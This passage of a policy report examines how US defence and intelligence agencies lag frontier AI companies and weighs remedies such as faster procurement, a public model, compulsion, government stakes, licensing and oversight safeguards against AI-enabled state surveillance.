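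Nobody outside China can reliably measure the lag. In the 2025 Economist article, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology said there was still a huge gap in what Americans knew about Chinese military and intelligence use of DeepSeek. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American spies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had penetrated few of its technology companies. A secret programme with early access to the best Chinese models could exist without appearing in any tender.

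### What the race with China changes

When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development in 2026, some people in the administration responded by asking about China. They believe the United States leads by roughly six months and fear losing that lead. The AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking, where two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures compare released models, so the lead could be longer or shorter if internal models were included.

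Slowing American companies so that agencies can catch up would shorten this lead. But the American government's lead also depends on how soon each country's agencies can use new models. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead of Chinese ones, American agencies wait *a* months after a model's release before they can use it, and Chinese agencies wait *c* months. The American agencies' lead over Chinese agencies is then *L* + *c* − *a*. If the companies' lead is six months, American agencies wait seven months and Chinese agencies wait one, the two governments are level. Cutting a month from the American agencies' wait would help them as much as adding a month to the companies' lead.

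We can use the same sum to work out when a pause would make sense. Suppose American companies stop for three months and Chinese ones don't, so that *L* falls to three. If the agencies use the time to cut their wait from seven months to two, they end up two months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. If their wait stays the same, they end up three months behind. A pause doesn't give an agency a better model than it would have had anyway, so the value of a pause depends on whether officials use the time to install chips and speed up approvals.

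A state still benefits somewhat when its companies lead in AI. American companies used their lead to repair common software and to warn the NSA about weak encryption. But a country can be the best equipped to attack without having the strongest models. Those models are American, yet Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks China is probably the country best equipped for an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

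The effect of a slowdown on the American lead also depends on who slows down. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, but the United States would lose that time only if OpenAI and Google waited too. Chinese companies learn partly from American models through distillation, so later American releases would also slow them somewhat. If China agreed to the same delay, the lead would not change. The Times article reports that some Chinese officials have privately raised the idea of arms control for AI, although nobody yet knows how it would work.

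## Ways to close the gap and the dangers they create

The government could narrow the gap by slowing the companies, buying their models faster, building its own, compelling companies to hand theirs over, or becoming a part owner of the companies. These remedies differ in whether they help the state build, control or use AI. The costs and times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | What the state gains | Cost to the state | Time until it works | Main danger |
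|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy faster | Use | Billions of dollars a year | Months | Dependence on suppliers, hurried testing |
| Build a public frontier model | Building, control and use | Tens to hundreds of billions | Years | One group holds the strongest AI |
| Compel companies | Use, perhaps some control | Compensation and lawsuits | Weeks to years | Companies stop cooperating |
| Own part or all of them | Money, or control with enough votes | From nothing to trillions | Months to years | The state profits from firms it regulates |
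| Hold them back | Some control, no use | Delayed benefits | Weeks if companies agree, longer by law | Foreign rivals catch up |

### Buying faster

NSPM-11, the security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026, relies mostly on faster buying. The White House gave the defence and intelligence agencies until 3 October to update their procurement so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. By the same date, they had to start exchanging data and models across their separate secure networks, which could keep agencies from repeating each other's work. A computing roadmap, due on 3 September, was supposed to include new high-security data centres and a "test range" for trying AI on national security tasks.

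Agencies must also use special hiring and pay powers, train staff in what current models can and can't do, and help set up a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on. Companies that want help against spies can get threat intelligence, practice attacks, employee vetting and better protection for their data centres.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the agencies had delivered by December. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to publish the roadmap or the procurement changes, and it provides for a classified annex. The clearest public progress is that the Pentagon had received new Gemini and ChatGPT models by the end of August. But Hegseth had set his 30-day target in January, so the memorandum probably had little to do with it. The data centres and the test range also need money from Congress.

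Better procurement could still help narrow the gap. The AI firms Bowne studied disliked fixed requirements and preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on.

Even with instant delivery, the companies would keep their internal lead, which in the earlier example still put them ahead by a factor of 1.7. Agencies would also still depend on suppliers. Installing models faster would leave agencies less time to test them.

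### Adopting AI too late, then too fast

*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, describes two ways a government that adopts AI slowly could fail. It covers the whole federal government, including civilian agencies that move more slowly than the military.

She calls one failure "state capacity collapse". AI speeds up events and makes companies' activities harder to follow, while officials still work with old tools. Suppose a regulator can check 100 company reports a week. If the companies use AI to produce 1,000, the regulator can check only a tenth of them. The government still exists and holds elections, but it can understand or prevent less and less of what happens.

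The other failure is to adopt AI in a rush after years of delay. A crisis persuades officials that they need advanced AI at once, and they install it without proper tests. By then the systems are more powerful, fewer companies may sell them, and the agencies have little experience with them. Suppose a system has a serious fault that shows up within three months of real use. An agency that first tries the system in one of its 50 offices will probably find the fault there. An agency that installs it everywhere in a week will have the fault in all 50.

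Vaintrob's evidence that the government was behind is from early 2025. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has since sped up, although a few large agencies still do most of it. The Pentagon now wants every new model within a month, so it may have more reason to worry about adopting AI too hastily than about collapse, while the opposite may still be true of a small civilian regulator.

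Vaintrob wants agencies to buy pre-approved systems more easily, hire technical staff and organize their data, because these steps make adoption faster and safer. She warns against burdensome safety rules, since agencies will drop them in a crisis, when the rules matter most. She also suggests that experts outside the government form emergency teams and prepare tools for officials to adopt quickly.

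One reader objected in the online discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap* that tools prepared outside government would still need approval, procurement and training, which are what make the government slow. This is a good objection for tools but a weaker one for people, who can start work as soon as they have clearance. NSPM-11's reserve of experts could therefore help in a crisis, provided that officials vet its members beforehand. Another reader wanted more about the harm that dependence on AI could do, though Vaintrob does list such harms, including the danger that whoever controls the government's AI could use it to subvert democratic decisions.

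### Building a public frontier model

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a public AI project. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in the order that launched it in November 2025. It links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train scientific models and have AI agents plan and test experiments. NSPM-11 also required the energy secretary to use the mission for national security work. But it is more like a shared laboratory than a rival to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were among the two dozen organisations that had agreed to take part by the end of 2025.

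Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies, and that none should decide alone how to use it. The companies might join a venture with the government and work for it much as defence contractors do, with the core researchers at a secure site. He didn't think outright nationalisation was necessary. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

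If each H100-equivalent costs $35,000, including its share of the building and power supply, the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $60 billion. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, so a public project that only trained models and did research might need $30 billion. That is close to what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. But OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold in each of the two previous years. At that rate, the public project would have to spend about $90 billion more in its second year to keep up, unless chips got cheaper.

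The government could afford this project, since it spends about a trillion dollars a year on defence, but the project would cost ten times the $9 billion that the White House approved for the spy agencies' chips. Companies have considered spending on the same scale. Generous and colleagues mention a single $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing. The project would also have to hire researchers away from the companies, and it would produce nothing useful for years if its managers chose the wrong methods.

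A cheaper option is for the government to run companies' models on its own computers. Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to search on a very large scale for threats that AI could create. They point out that no theory can predict what breakthroughs 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would make, so the country has to run them to find out. The government would get much better warning of dangerous discoveries but would still depend on companies for the models.

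### Compelling companies to help

The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, direct scarce materials and services to defence work, and pay to expand production. In March 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients, and the company delivered 30,000 by about the end of August. General Motors had already started preparing, so the case is weaker evidence that the act would work on an unwilling supplier.

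The act is well suited to the shortage of chips. Chips are ordinary commercial products with a waiting list, and the government can demand that its orders be filled first. A company would find it hard to argue that it doesn't sell chips or data centre space.

These priority orders are harder to apply to models, because the rules let a company reject orders for things it doesn't supply or from buyers who won't accept its usual terms. The Pentagon could probably demand the version of Claude that Anthropic already sells. If it demanded a version without Anthropic's limits, the company could reply that it makes no such product and that the limits are among its usual terms. It might also argue that the government can't force it to train a model to express things the company disagrees with. No court has settled these questions, because the Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead.

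Taking the weights would be more drastic still. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. A president who acts without Congress could quickly lose in court. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June.

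Even if the government lawfully seizes a company's AI, it gets only what exists that day, because it can't make researchers stay and build the next model. Compulsion therefore works best in a short emergency. If officials used it often, companies would have more reason to hide their best work.

### Taking a stake

On the day he signed NSPM-11, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. People who agree on little else supported the idea. Sam Altman proposed that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a one-time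 50% tax on the biggest AI companies' stock, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would use the votes from those shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

A small stake in an AI company would bring the government money but little power. The government got no board seat when it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. It has more say over US Steel through a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the company from moving its model weights abroad, for example, at almost no cost to taxpayers.

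The state's financial interest could also make it a worse regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would then gain from the company's growth. The government would also have an interest in whether a company may release a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). If the government held 5% of a $2 trillion company and delaying a dangerous model reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $10 billion.

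Sanders's plan would give the public real control, but it depends heavily on who sits on the commission. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. A president who could later dismiss them at will could gain a great deal of influence over the leading AI companies at once.

Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for full public ownership and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. Some people in and around the administration disagree. David Sacks has warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*), and the Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC in September that he hoped the government would not take stakes (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to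 reject government stakes*).

According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, claims that Anthropic and OpenAI want the state involved because it would protect them from lawsuits and financial trouble. Karp has his own reasons to prefer partnership, since Palantir depends largely on government contracts. Il Foglio adds that a state can keep its data under national control and check how a system works without owning the company that makes it.

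Government ownership of an AI company would only indirectly help an agency that lacks good AI. Even if the government bought all of Anthropic, the NSA would still need suitable chips, security approval and trained staff.

Officials can also gain control of AI companies without buying them, through contracts, security rules, export orders and informal pressure. Some writers call this "soft nationalization". The 2026 export order and officials' approval of companies' early-access partners both fit this description. This approach is quick and cheap, but the rules are often secret, and citizens can't tell whether a company or an official made a decision.

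### Holding the companies back

Slowing AI progress makes a given delay less harmful. In the earlier example, a nine-month lag puts the companies ahead by a factor of 4.8. If AI's ability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the factor would fall to about 2.2 even if the agency did nothing.

A licensing law would require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. It could also require the company to show officials a model when its own staff start using it. The company might also have to supply a copy for defence, which would reduce its lead from using models internally before release. Faster government buying can't reduce that lead. But a licence gives officials a veto, and their government may also be competing with other customers for early access.

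In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for a slower pace and more state oversight. Altman also favoured federal rules. The administration refused. Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

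One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing American companies would not stop adversaries. This is a strong argument against a long American pause that other countries ignore, but a much weaker one against a licence that lets most work continue. Michael doubts that any regulation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule requiring companies to isolate their hacking tests properly might well have prevented it.

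Companies can agree to slow AI development sooner than Congress can pass a law, but they risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would require risk management and outside evaluation. The bill would give the government more information about the companies' models but no control over the pace of development.

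### One project or several

A government that reached the frontier by building, seizing or buying advanced AI might merge the companies' work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether that would be wise.

Part of the case for merging is that a single project would have no Western rival, so it would have less reason to neglect precautions than several companies in a race. It could also pool everyone's chips, build a larger lead over China and use the extra time to pause before the most dangerous stage.

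The gain from pooling companies' compute may be modest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 2.6 times what OpenAI used alone. With compute growing fourfold a year, pooling would provide a one-time gain equal to about eight months of growth. Forethought adds that China might merge its own projects in response, and that a larger bureaucracy might produce fewer new ideas. Politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it hard to pause when a pause was needed.

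Security could improve, because the state would protect one set of systems instead of several. But the project would be a far more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start sooner. The government could also help several companies protect themselves, as NSPM-11's partnerships are meant to do.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Rival companies have the skill to examine each other's systems and a motive to expose wrongdoing, and they have to sell good models to the public to stay in business. A single project would remove these pressures and tie itself closely to the president. Its designers could restrict its lobbying and let many firms adapt and sell its models, but a powerful project could later drop those policies more easily than it could end competition between companies.

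Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. Events in 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and a single project might have had no other developer to learn from. But even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, accepts that several developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

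### A government that nobody can match

If the government had far stronger AI than anyone else, it could watch people far more cheaply than any earlier state could. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million officers. Suppose that 260 million American adults each produce 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded speech, and that a cheap model reads a million words for 15 cents. Reading all of it would cost about $140 million a year. The government would still have to collect the words, but a shortage of people to read them would no longer limit surveillance.

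This surveillance doesn't require a monopoly on the best AI, or even an especially good model, but a monopoly would make it harder to discover and resist. Journalists couldn't use equally good AI to analyse leaked files, defence lawyers couldn't use it to challenge the state's evidence, and opposition parties couldn't use it to protect their computers.

The US government has used surveillance to punish people before. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme secretly disrupted political groups, and in 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King Jr. a letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The public learned of the programme because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. Congress investigated, and in 1978 it passed a law requiring court orders for much domestic intelligence surveillance. This kind of correction could fail if a future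 government used AI to find leakers before they acted and to predict which officials might object. Leaders could then entrench themselves without a coup, by investigating their opponents and rewarding supporters until elections no longer threatened them.

Such a monopoly is a distant prospect in December 2026, when agencies are struggling to get what companies already sell. But civil liberties groups think the rules on agencies' use of AI are already weakening. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises NSPM-11 for cancelling a Biden-era memorandum. A framework published with that earlier memorandum had prohibited certain uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and listed minimum precautions for agencies. NSPM-11 promises to respect constitutional rights but has no comparable framework. EPIC also objects that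 the new memorandum refers to the liberties of "American citizens", since the Constitution protects noncitizens in the country too.

In its defence, the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and orders officials to write a new policy on AI in security systems within 90 days. EPIC wrote four days after the signing, before that policy was due. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the memorandum as a modernisation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights, so someone an agency had wrongly watched couldn't sue under it. The Biden framework was an executive policy too, which is why the next president could cancel it.

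### Safeguards against both companies and the state

One measure that reduces the danger from both companies and the government is to give Congress and the courts AI as good as the agencies have. Vaintrob warns that the balance of power between branches could shift without any plot, because the offices with the best AI can take on more work. This measure would take little compute. At the consumer rate used earlier for the Pentagon's staff, the roughly 20,000 people who work for Congress would need fewer than 20 H100-equivalents. A committee that wanted to search an agency's records for abuses would need many more, along with access to the records. It could also use the same AI to check what companies tell it.

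Independent testing protects soldiers from faulty products and citizens from misuse, but the testers must not depend on whoever they test. The NSA also wants to use the models it tests, so it has a reason to withhold some results. Kupor says the task force is looking at ways for the government to verify companies' safety claims itself. Someone outside the agencies should also check the government's own systems. Inspectors inside the executive branch are vulnerable to dismissal. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate those who had sued. Evaluators who report to Congress would be harder to remove.

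Agencies should also keep records of what they ask AI to do. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions, in force since 8 September, that require software teams to record which models and versions they used and let authorised officials audit AI services. The instructions also require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for safety or security. Similar records of intelligence work could reveal an unlawful search, a spy copying files or a supplier's model behaving strangely.

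The FBI's experience suggests that such records help if someone reads them. Officials who reviewed its searches of a foreign intelligence database found improper searches for protesters and donors to a political campaign. After the bureau tightened its rules and stopped including that database in searches by default, its yearly searches for Americans fell from about 3 million to about 119,000. Many of the earlier searches were probably careless rather than malicious, but the logs let reviewers find both kinds. An agency could still alter or withhold its logs, so a court or another outside body should hold a copy.

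Legal limits would give the reviewers rules to enforce. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and fund independent evaluation, so that neither a company nor the executive sets the limits alone. A statute could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to profile anyone in the United States, even from data it bought. It could protect noncitizens as well as citizens and let people sue over violations. A company would also no longer have to defend the same limit in a contract, as Anthropic tried to do.

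A president might ignore such a law, and Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. But the agencies can't build their new secret data centres without money from Congress. Congress could release that money in stages, and only after outside reviewers confirmed that the logs and tests were in place.
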